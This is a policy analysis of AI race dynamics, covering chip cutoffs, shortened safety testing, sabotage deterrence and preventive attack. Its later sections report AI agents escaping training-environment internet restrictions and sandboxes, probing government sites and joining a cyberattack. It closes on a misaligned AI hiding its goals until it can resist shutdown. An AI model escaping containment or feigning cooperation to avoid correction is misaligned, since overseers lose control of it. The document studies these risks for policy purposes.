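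### A race in which skimping buys speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

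Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But the team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More rivals and more enmity both reduce safety. A higher μ raises it, because ability then decides the race and skimping helps less.

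The table gives the chance of disaster from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when μ is 2. At that value, giving up all safety raises a score by half the range of ability.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

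The race is more dangerous when teams know more about their own or their rivals' abilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, knows when to take risks. Adding rivals usually increases the danger too. The exception is when teams know only their own abilities and ability matters a great deal, because the best of many teams is probably strong enough to win safely.

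In the model, when all teams' abilities are public, the leading team's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity (*e*), up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.6, the risk of disaster is 40 percent. A cutoff that reduced the leader's ability by 0.3 would raise the risk to 70 percent, while one that reduced the second team's ability by 0.3 would lower it to 10 percent. The model does not include time, so it can represent the loss of ability from a cutoff but not the rush before it.

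### When both sides would suffer the catastrophe

Fear of a disaster might be expected to slow such a race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it does not if the disaster would hit everyone. Two rivals are close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of the intellectual work that people do. Whoever deploys it first pays a cost *I*. With probability π the AI is safe and produces a prize *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise both sides suffer a loss *D*. The payoffs are

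leader: π(1 − *S*)*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: π*SV* − (1 − π)*D*.

Suppose the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), π is 0.7, *V* is 40, *D* is 100 and *I* is 10. Leading is then worth 28 − 30 − 10 = −12 on average, and following is worth −30. Deploying has a negative expected payoff, but it is still 18 better than letting the rival deploy. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, leading would be worth −42 and following −60, and the gap would still be 18. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both payoffs and cancels out, so a rival deploys whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, which here means whenever the prize is above about 14.

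A project that considered only its own expected gains and losses would wait until the prize exceeded 57. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range below 57 where competition makes each side deploy even though it expects to lose by doing so. Doubling *D* raises the top of that range to 100. A planner who counted both sides' losses would wait for a prize of 100 in the original example and 186 with *D* doubled.

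A project that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has a stronger reason to hurry. If it thinks the rival's AI would be safe with probability 0.6 instead of 0.7, the expected payoff from following is −40. In this case, assuming a worse catastrophe widens the gap between the payoffs from hurrying and following.

One of Tan's two proposed remedies is a liability that falls on the leader alone and so doesn't cancel out. If the leader pays only if its AI fails, a liability of 2*D*, twice the cost of global ruin, makes it wait as long as the planner would. Tan concedes that nobody could put up that much, but smaller sums would still help. In practice, Tan would have developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not disaster follows. Because the forfeit is certain, the deposit can be smaller than the formula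 implies, and in the example 60 would be enough instead of 200.

The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, promising the follower about 43 percent of it would make deployment match the planner's choice. At 50 percent, neither side would gain anything by going first.

### When restraint can hold

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) are more hopeful in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*.

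A country whose rival is cautious can raise its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x* by accelerating. It therefore has no reason to accelerate if

*c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

Suppose that being first is worth 100 more than being second and that *x* is 0.3. Accelerating against a cautious rival then gains 20. If the shared loss is 10, both countries accelerate, although both would be better off if they both held back. If it is 30, neither gains by accelerating while the other holds back. Mutual acceleration is also stable, so each country still needs a way to check that the other is holding back.

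In Abraham and colleagues' model, a worse catastrophe makes restraint easier, but it makes no difference to Tan's result. Tan explains that their model describes a choice made before the race starts, whereas Tan's own begins with the rival already accelerating. Once the rival has accelerated, the shared harm cancels out in both models, because the country suffers it whether or not it accelerates too.

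The two results fit into one model in which the rival deploys with probability *r* if the project waits. In Tan's example, waiting is then worth −30*r* and deploying is worth −12, so the project should deploy only if *r* is above 0.4. This threshold rises to 0.7 if the loss from the catastrophe is 200, and to 0.94 if it is 1,000. The size of a shared catastrophe is therefore irrelevant only when a project is certain that someone else will deploy.

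### What a cutoff date changes

Threatening to cut off one country's chips can lead both that country and its rival to abandon restraint. Suppose being first is worth 100, and both countries lose 30 if either accelerates. If both stay cautious, the threatened country has a 0.5 chance of being first, which the cutoff would reduce to 0.3. Accelerating before the cutoff would give it a 0.7 chance. The threat therefore raises its expected gain from accelerating from 20 to 40, which exceeds the loss of 30. The country accelerates, and its rival does the same because it will suffer the shared loss anyway.

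A fixed date also weakens cooperation that depends on the threat of future punishment. Abraham and colleagues consider a game in which two countries repeatedly choose their pace and can punish a breach by accelerating later. If accelerating is tempting in every round and both countries know which round is last, neither has a reason to hold back in that round, because no punishment can follow. Knowing this, they have no reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the start. Cooperation can survive if they don't know when the game will end. A chip cutoff fits this model only loosely, because the two governments will still have to deal with each other after the chips stop.

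In Tan's model, a deadline also leaves less time to make the AI safe. The chance of safety is π = 1 − *e*^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research, λ is how quickly that research succeeds, and *e* is the mathematical constant. If λ is 0.1 a month, 12 months of research give a 70 percent chance of safety, 6 months give 45 percent and 3 months give 26 percent. After 6 months in the original example, leading is worth about −47 and following about −55, so the project still deploys.

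A cutoff can also reduce deadline pressure on the supplier's side. Tan argues that if monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader could be careful. But a rival that sees itself about to lose might deploy an unsafe system early. A long notice period risks provoking that early deployment before the cutoff gives the leader time to be careful.

### How long developers test

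The clearest evidence that deadlines shorten testing comes from OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving testers days to check new models, in some cases less than a week. Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the Financial Times report to eight people familiar with the testing, who described fewer resources as well as less time. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

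In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date.

In response to the 2025 report, OpenAI said that automated tests had made its evaluations faster. This is plausible, and would mean that a week of testing in 2025 covered more than a week in 2023. But automated tests check for problems that someone has already thought of, so they are a poor substitute for the two months it took to find an unexpected one.

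There is more public evidence for 2026 about missing safeguards than about how many days developers spent on testing. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers who have written papers with senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, told Fortune that developers had often not applied safeguards to models in internal use. In September OpenAI said it would let outside groups test models during training as well as before launch, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Testing during training would at least mean that some of the testing happens earlier than the last few weeks before launch.

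A legal minimum for testing time would protect it more directly. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that developers should register each new version of a powerful model with an auditor, then use it only for safety testing for at least 10 days, rising perhaps to 90. Developers could keep training the model during that period, so the rule would not waste chips they were about to lose.

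City AM attributes the shorter tests to OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and xAI, and none of these deadlines came from a threatened cutoff. A cutoff could create stronger pressure to skip a check, because a developer that postpones a training run past the cutoff may lose the run, while one that postpones a launch by a week to finish its tests loses a week of its lead.

### Schedule pressure in software and spaceflight

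Research on software does not show that deadlines always harm quality. In a 2014 experiment by Mäntylä and colleagues, 54 people wrote test cases and reviewed requirements, with and without time pressure. They worked more efficiently under pressure, with no significant loss of effectiveness. In a 2009 study of projects at a large technology company, Nan and Harter expected moderate pressure to help and heavy pressure to hurt. They found this pattern for budget pressure but not for schedule pressure.

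Short exercises and ordinary business software are a limited guide to dangerous systems, where one missed fault can matter more than average output. Austin's 2001 model of software teams focuses on faults that managers can't see. In the model, developers who fear the consequences of missing a deadline take hidden shortcuts. A very aggressive deadline can remove this temptation, because nobody blames a developer for missing a date that everyone expected to miss. A supply cutoff doesn't remove it, because chip deliveries stop on the cutoff date even if managers forgive delays.

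Deadlines for Mars missions are more like a cutoff, because Earth and Mars line up favourably only about every 26 months and a spacecraft that isn't ready has to wait. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in December 1999, probably because the software registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as a landing and shut off the engines. Engineers had run a test that might have exposed the fault, but the sensors were wired wrongly, and they didn't repeat the test after correcting the wiring. A review led by Thomas Young concluded that NASA had fixed the launch date, budget, rocket and scientific goals, which left risk as the only thing that could vary.

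In December 2015, NASA gave up the 2016 launch window for its InSight lander because it could not stop a leak in the main instrument. InSight launched in 2018 and landed safely. The delay was expensive, but NASA knew when it could next launch, whereas an AI developer that delays when facing a supply cutoff may not get another chance.

The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 also found signs of schedule pressure. NASA managers had a screensaver counting down to a space station deadline in February 2004, and they had kept flying after insulating foam struck the shuttle on an earlier mission. Accident investigations tend to overstate the effect of deadlines because they don't examine hurried missions that succeed.

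### OpenAI stops its own training

The strongest recent evidence on the other side also comes from OpenAI. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in one of its training runs got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the company then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause to the eleven days from 20 September to 1 October, although the wider stop must have been somewhat shorter.

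OpenAI set conditions, rather than a date, for resuming. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap, then attack its own systems to look for others. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the AI agents used in these attacks found new routes to the internet and ways to escape hardened virtual machines. OpenAI has since argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

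Over the summer, the company had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its own systems were involved in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. In August its largest planned run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic, by contrast, considered a pause unnecessary as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report.

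Tan predicts that such warning shots will not slow a race unless they change what the competitors stand to gain or lose. OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government sites, while a close rival carried on. The incidents hurt mainly OpenAI. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, describes pressure from lawmakers and the embarrassment of having to warn federal agencies about the agents' behaviour. In Tan's model, a private loss of this kind does not cancel out as a loss shared by all competitors would, so the pause seems to fit his argument for liability.

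It also set OpenAI back less than a pause before a cutoff would have, because OpenAI still had its chips on 2 October. A developer that paused for eleven days during a 90-day notice period would use up 12 percent of its remaining time and might be unable to finish.

### When a shortage buys time for safety

Once a cutoff has taken effect, it may help safety, because a developer with fewer chips trains powerful models more slowly, which gives researchers longer to study its existing ones. OpenAI's August pause gives this some support. While much of the work on its Astra models was waiting to move to more secure systems, the company moved safety and alignment work first. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, similarly reported that it had shifted resources towards safety. But OpenAI was slowing down for the sake of safety, whereas a developer that slows down because it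 has lost chips may put its best people to work on getting more from those it has left, as DeepSeek did to work around the slow connections on its H800s.

Safety work may also lose some of its share of compute when compute is scarce. When demand for Astra strained OpenAI's capacity in September 2026, the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan to protect service for existing ones, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Safety research brings in no subscriptions, so a company trying to save both money and chips may protect it less than it protects customer service.

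Under Tan's formula for safety, a shortage raises the chance of safety only if it lengthens the time before deployment by a larger factor than it slows safety research. If a shortage doubles that time from 6 to 12 months and research continues at the same rate, the chance of safety rises from 45 to 70 percent. If the shortage also halves the rate of research, the chance stays at 45 percent.

A supply cutoff is most likely to help safety research when that research depends more on people than on chips, or when the developer or a regulator reserves compute for it. The cutoff must also take effect quickly enough to keep the developer from rushing development before supplies stop.

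The effect of a cutoff on safety work also depends on the project's competitors. If a cutoff slows a project that is already behind, the leader can spend its longer lead on safety, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model, or on training a stronger AI system. If the cutoff slows the leader while a close rival keeps its chips, the leader gets its extra six months only by letting the rival catch up.

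## Whether threats of sabotage or attack slow an AI race

A government that can't cut off a rival's chip supply can still try to sabotage the chips the rival has. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the threat of sabotage to restrain AI projects. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

The threat of sabotage or attack applies to any state that tries to build superintelligence alone. Its rivals have a reason to stop the project whether or not they expect it to succeed, because the state could dominate all others if it keeps control of its AI and would endanger them if it loses control.

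Hendrycks and colleagues think stopping a rival's AI project would be fairly easy. A data centre above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, would cost several hundred billion dollars in all, and would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal employees. They argue that a state that understood this would expect to lose its project before finishing it and would hold back even without a treaty. The standoff would give states time to work out how to verify each other's AI work.

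The sabotage could start small. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder and want rivals to discuss it openly, so that nobody mistakes a minor attack for the start of a war.

| Step | Examples | Would the target notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading the messages of a developer's staff | Probably not |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, degrading a training run, making chips fail more often | It might blame a fault |
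| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling a data centre or its power plant | Yes, but perhaps not who did it |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power plant | Yes |
| Broader hostilities | Striking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI | Yes |

### How sabotage differs from a supply cutoff

Sabotage can take effect much faster than most cutoffs. A cyberattack can stop a training run the same day, whereas the American chip rule of November 2026 gave existing data centres 90 days, and a ban on lithography machines might take years to slow a project.

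A project threatened with sabotage also has no date to plan around, whereas one facing a cutoff in February can count backwards to decide when to start its training run. Because sabotage could end the run at any time, the threatened project has reason to shorten the period in which it is exposed, or to hide.

After a cutoff, a government can offer to issue licences again in return for compliance, but it can't give back a data centre it has destroyed. Covert sabotage is easier for the target to repair, since a developer can restart a damaged training run from an earlier saved copy once it finds the problem.

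Unlike licensing rules, which are public, covert sabotage works best when nobody notices it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which gives an attacker cover. But a developer that blames a software bug will fix it and carry on, so the sabotage delays the project without giving anyone a reason to abandon it.

Threats of sabotage and threats of a supply cutoff overlap when the sabotage would target the supply chain. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) note that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A government could do this by denying export licences or sabotaging a chip factory.

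### Where to draw the line

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI development has no trigger for a response as obvious as a nuclear attack is in nuclear deterrence. If the United States approaches superintelligence through many small improvements, China may never see one that seems worth starting a war over.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research is a suitable red line. In such research, many AI systems design the next generation without human researchers. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year.

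Fully automated AI research is a better red line than "AGI", which people define in many ways, but its boundary is still unclear. AI systems already do part of the work at leading developers, and their share can rise gradually. A company could therefore easily get around the rule in small steps, like Schelling's child who wades deeper while claiming not to have gone swimming. It could keep a few people approving experiments they no longer understand and truthfully say that its research was not fully automated.

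Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need an exact line. American officials have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold.

Wildeford and Delaney use the same American policy to argue the opposite. A Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project might provoke a nuclear response, so China might not dare to launch one. If vague threats deter as effectively as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, they could deter both the AI project and the sabotage. The country with more to lose would probably back down, but it isn't clear in advance which country that would be.

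### Seeing what a rival is doing

A state that threatens sabotage or attack also has to know when its rival has crossed the line. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) lists four difficulties. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much, and satellites can't photograph it. Progress may come too quickly for spies to report it in time. The work is spread over many laboratories. Spying on a rival's project also looks much like stealing from it, so the monitoring itself can raise tensions.

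Arnold's main example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025 even though the United States had watched Chinese AI for years.

A government might mistakenly attack a rival that is only buying chips for an ordinary cloud service, or might miss a real breakthrough. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that intelligence agencies raise an alarm 80 percent of the time if it is and 10 percent of the time if it isn't. Only about 30 percent of their alarms would then be correct. A government that expected an attack to work might still attack on such an alarm if it thought being dominated was more than about 3.4 times as bad as the consequences of attacking.

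Each side would know the other was reasoning like this. Arnold describes how this could spiral, with a state attacking because it expects its rival to attack as soon as the rival thinks it is ahead.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous but argue that any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM. They think MAIM would reduce the problem by giving states a reason to accept inspections. They also expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. If automation made research ten times faster, though, a rival would make what was previously two and a half years of progress in the three months a government took to notice and decide.

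Their answer on inspections is the stronger one, but states would have to set up the inspections before either side came close to the line. Until inspections are in place, the threat of sabotage gives a project good reason to hide its progress.

### A project that could finish before it is hit

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Michael Mazarr points out that a state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks could then prevent the attack. A project that believes this has a motive to speed up. Of the objections, this is the most relevant to supply cutoffs.

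Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection from an earlier essay by Iskander Rehman, Mazarr and Karl Mueller. The objection is that a state that gives up its AI project to avoid sabotage loses roughly what the sabotage would have destroyed.

Some algebra shows when this matters. Let *V* be the value of finishing the project, *h* the chance that a rival disables it first, and *C* any harm the attack does beyond ending the project. If giving up is worth nothing, trying is worth

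(1 − *h*)*V* − *hC*.

If *C* is zero, trying is worthwhile even when the project has only a 1 percent chance of surviving. A threat that endangers only the project therefore can't deter it.

Now let *V* and *C* both be 100. A project that works at a normal pace and has a 60 percent chance of being hit expects to lose 20, so that pace isn't worthwhile. If hurrying lowers the chance to 40 percent, the project expects to gain 20 by hurrying. The threat then leads it to work recklessly instead of giving up.

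A larger *C* would make the threat more effective. Striking a data centre that also serves paying customers would do the target more harm than forcing it to cancel one training run, and the top of the escalation ladder includes targets unrelated to AI. But the more damage an attack does, the more likely it is to start a war, and the harder it is to believe that anyone would order it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats could be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence. If rivals threaten the most dangerous methods first, the state might choose safer ones. It would also have to spend money on protecting its data centres, which would leave less for research, and the protection would warn its rivals. These effects could slow a project with years of work ahead, but a project that expects to finish within weeks would have little reason to change its methods or protect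 its data centres.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Most governments consider it legitimate to train an AI model and outrageous to bomb a data centre. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) can work until this changes. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to change as officials come to understand the stakes, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

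The officials also have to believe that superintelligence is coming, because otherwise they have little reason to risk a war over a large training run. Mazarr finds that most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. IAPS notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

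An attack might also fail. Mazarr thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that an attacker needs to disable only the most dangerous project, which for now runs in a few very large data centres. The number of targets depends partly on whether developers learn to spread training over many smaller sites.

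The participants also disagree about whether data centres should be easy to attack. MAIM depends on their vulnerability, so Hendrycks and colleagues favour formal understandings against hardening them, which they compare to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient, so that an enemy would expect an attack to achieve little and would have less reason to launch one.

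Resilient data centres would be safer once they existed, but building them is dangerous because a rival that sees a project moving underground might decide to strike while it still can. Resilience would protect reckless projects as well as careful ones, so it might reduce the risk of war without slowing the race.

### Slower, perhaps, but not stopped

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give deterrence qualified support in *Against racing to AGI*. They think the prospect of theft or sabotage makes racing less attractive, because a state that pulls ahead may not keep its lead. They illustrate this with a simple game between two countries.

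| | Value of holding back | Value of racing, as supporters of racing see it | Value of racing, after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other country holds back | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| The other country races | 0 | 2 | 1 |

On the supporters' numbers, a country should race whatever the other does. On the revised numbers, it gains nothing by racing if the other holds back, but it should still race if it expects the other to. Only the order of the numbers is meaningful. Sabotage is one of several reasons for the revision, along with the theft of models and the danger of losing control of them.

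Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that deterrence could stop AI progress for good. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let developers match today's largest training runs with much smaller data centres, which would be harder to find and destroy. Deterrence could still give safety research more time while it lasted.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that a project with thousands of AI systems fixing its software might become almost impossible to hack, leaving missiles as the only credible threat. A state might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous model there. Competition under deterrence could also lead states to build AI systems designed to overpower opponents, which might make those systems harder to control. They can't say whether deterrence would reduce the danger from misaligned AI overall.

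Attacks on nuclear programmes have had varied results. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed around 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in about 2009, but Iran replaced them and its output of enriched uranium kept rising. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme that was more determined than the work it replaced. But Syria apparently never rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007.

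In all three cases the attacker was much stronger than its target, or could at least expect no nuclear retaliation. China would have neither advantage if it attacked an American AI project. Iraq's response is still a useful warning, because an AI project can also continue in secret, and its most important assets are files that it can copy.

### When a state might attack outright

Hendrycks and colleagues treat physical attack as a last resort and probably an unnecessary one. Researchers at RAND have studied what might lead a state to choose it anyway. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in their framework:

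- the size, speed and permanence of the shift in power that the state expects
- how well an attack would work
- what it would cost
- whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable, including coercive demands once the rival is stronger

Attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to quickly and permanently bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. This fits Powell's condition for preventive war. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and much less reason to fight.

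*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the RAND report that Clark discusses, applies these variables to three scenarios. Like the working paper by Burdette and Demelash, it concludes that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

MAIM predicts nearly the reverse, that the country that is behind will sabotage the leader. In the RAND analysis, the greater danger comes from a leader that already has AGI and wants to keep it from everyone else. This is probably because such a leader could see what the technology did and would be attacking from a position of strength, while a country that was behind would have to start a war with a stronger opponent over a machine that might not work.

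The finding also gives a follower reason to fear that a leader that has withheld chips to stay ahead may use force once it builds AGI. A follower that expects this has a reason to hurry that no promise about chip sales would remove.

These are judgements about relative risk, since no state has been in any of these positions. Hendrycks and Khoja consider outright war more plausible for a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, if it loses hope of both sabotaging its rivals' projects and stealing their models. Such a country would have little to lose from a war that destroyed everyone's data centres.

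CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, urges US officials to rehearse when and how Washington might step in to keep China from reaching AGI. It includes military strikes on Chinese data centres among the options to study. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called the idea of striking data centres over their possible future use "the height of recklessness".

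In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attack shows that states regard data centres as targets, but because it was part of a wider war, it is not an example of a state trying to stop a rival's AI project.

### Why nuclear weapons may still deter

The case for attacking a rival's project depends on how much power AGI would confer. James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks most discussions exaggerate that power. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea is poor and has less than half of South Korea's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Economic growth from AGI, however rapid, wouldn't change this.

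A country with AGI could escape nuclear deterrence only by destroying all its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or blocking every one that survived. Fearon considers both very unlikely. A disarming strike would involve thousands of steps that nobody could test together, including finding every submarine and mobile launcher at the same moment. If the strike had 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 percent of the time, it would have only a 37 percent chance of complete success. Raising that chance to 99 percent would require each step to fail no more than about once in 100,000 attempts.

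The enemy could also respond by disconnecting its nuclear command systems from outside networks, deploying decoys or hiding missile submarines in large lakes. If missile defences became perfect, it could smuggle small nuclear weapons into the other country and leave them there. Fearon concludes that reaching AGI first wouldn't bring the sudden military advantage that would justify intensive arms racing or a preemptive attack.

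He allows for some exceptions. An AI that could control minds would defeat all these precautions. AI might also make a disarming strike somewhat more likely to succeed, and a nervous enemy's response could itself be dangerous.

Hendrycks and colleagues are less confident that nuclear forces would remain secure, suggesting that AI could reveal the positions of submarines and mobile launchers. They also describe weapons that would leave nuclear deterrence intact but give their owner enormous power, such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy another country's infrastructure. Fearon's argument is less reassuring about such weapons, because a country might hesitate to start a nuclear war in response to a cyberattack. But he also argues that the weaker side in a dispute over vital interests can raise the risk of nuclear war until the stronger side backs down.

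If Fearon is right, the threat in MAIM is weaker, because nuclear-armed countries have less reason to fear a rival's superintelligence and because striking their data centres is very risky. War over AI would therefore be less likely, but countries would also have less of the fear that was supposed to slow the race.

Leaders might not accept these arguments in time. A president who wrongly expected a rival's AI to disarm the country could order an attack that Fearon's reasoning would rule out.

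### What happens in games

Games can show how people might behave in situations that have never arisen. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the AI race, players run governments and technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a very powerful AI, and that the game's developers said this concern had been growing. Espionage and cyberattacks are common throughout the game. The companies still tend to race one another and often give safety less priority than they tell governments.

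This is some evidence that threats of attack don't stop a race. But the developers' conclusions rest on what the people running the games noticed, and players risk nothing by ordering a missile strike. Unlike in the RAND findings, players who are behind in the games attack those who are ahead, perhaps because the rules tell them that powerful AI is coming, while real decision-makers would be unsure.

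A mathematical model avoids the problem of careless players but relies on assumptions about what governments want. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that two countries racing for AGI would most likely end up sabotaging each other, and that the possibility of a preemptive strike makes this outcome less stable. Adding shared dangers such as misaligned AI to the model can create conditions for cooperation. In such a model, sabotage may slow both countries without deterring either, because each keeps pursuing AGI while damaging the other's work.

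### Does denying China chips make war over Taiwan more likely?

Taiwan makes almost all of the world's most advanced chips, so an attack on it would damage American AI more than an attack on any one data centre. Some critics of export controls argue that denying those chips to China gives Beijing less reason to avoid attacking the factories.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that American developers get 110 units of new compute a year, including 100 from Taiwan, and Chinese developers get 60, including 40 from Taiwan. A war that destroyed Taiwan's factories would leave the Americans with 10 units and the Chinese with 20. China would overtake the United States but lose two-thirds of its own supply. If export controls had already cut off China's 40 units from Taiwan, China would still overtake the United States, but the war would not reduce its supply.

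China benefits much less from Taiwan's best chip factories than it once did. Its share of TSMC's revenue fell from about a fifth in 2019 to about a tenth in 2021, after the United States stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei. In November 2024, TSMC stopped making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers on American orders. Copeland's theory that a country becomes more dangerous when it expects trade to end suggests that these cutoffs could make China more dangerous.

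The best opposing argument is that chips have little to do with whether China attacks Taiwan. Beijing's claim to the island is much older than the chip industry. In March 2021, 19 months before the first broad controls on AI chips, the American admiral Philip Davidson told Congress that China might move against Taiwan within six years. An invasion could bring war with the United States and the loss of most of China's foreign trade, which would matter far more to Beijing than a supply of AI chips.

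China could not expect to capture working factories either. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable their most advanced machines if China invaded Taiwan. Denying China chips may also weaken its armed forces, making an invasion less likely to succeed and so less tempting.

Selling China more chips might not restore its stake in Taiwan's safety either. Beijing's reluctance to let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong suggests it wants its companies to buy from Chinese suppliers. If it is determined to end their dependence on foreign chips, American sales can only slow that shift.

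Each argument is strongest for a different kind of attack. Export controls don't give China much reason to seize Taiwan's factories, because it couldn't run them. But under the controls, China would lose less by destroying the factories or blockading the island, and would gain more relative to the United States. This probably matters little to a government that sees AI as one industry among many, but it would matter a great deal to one that believed an American project still needed Taiwanese chips and was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

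Such a government would also have a reason to attack Taiwan before the chip factories and packaging plants planned for Arizona are running. Those plants would protect American developers from losing Taiwan's supply, so a later attack would do less to slow American AI, though China has shown no sign of planning an attack for that purpose.

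## How a misaligned AI system would weigh a coming cutoff

A government that expects a rival's new chip factories to open soon has a reason to act before they open. A misaligned AI system could have a similar reason to act before a cutoff, if it expects the cutoff to end its best chance of getting what it wants. But unlike a government, it has no army and owns no chips, and the people it would have to defeat can switch it off.

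### Reasons to wait

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the classic reason to expect a misaligned AI system to be patient. While the system is weak, its best strategy is to cooperate, because its developers would shut it down if they knew its goals. It keeps cooperating as it grows more capable and turns against its developers only once it is strong enough to win, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn.

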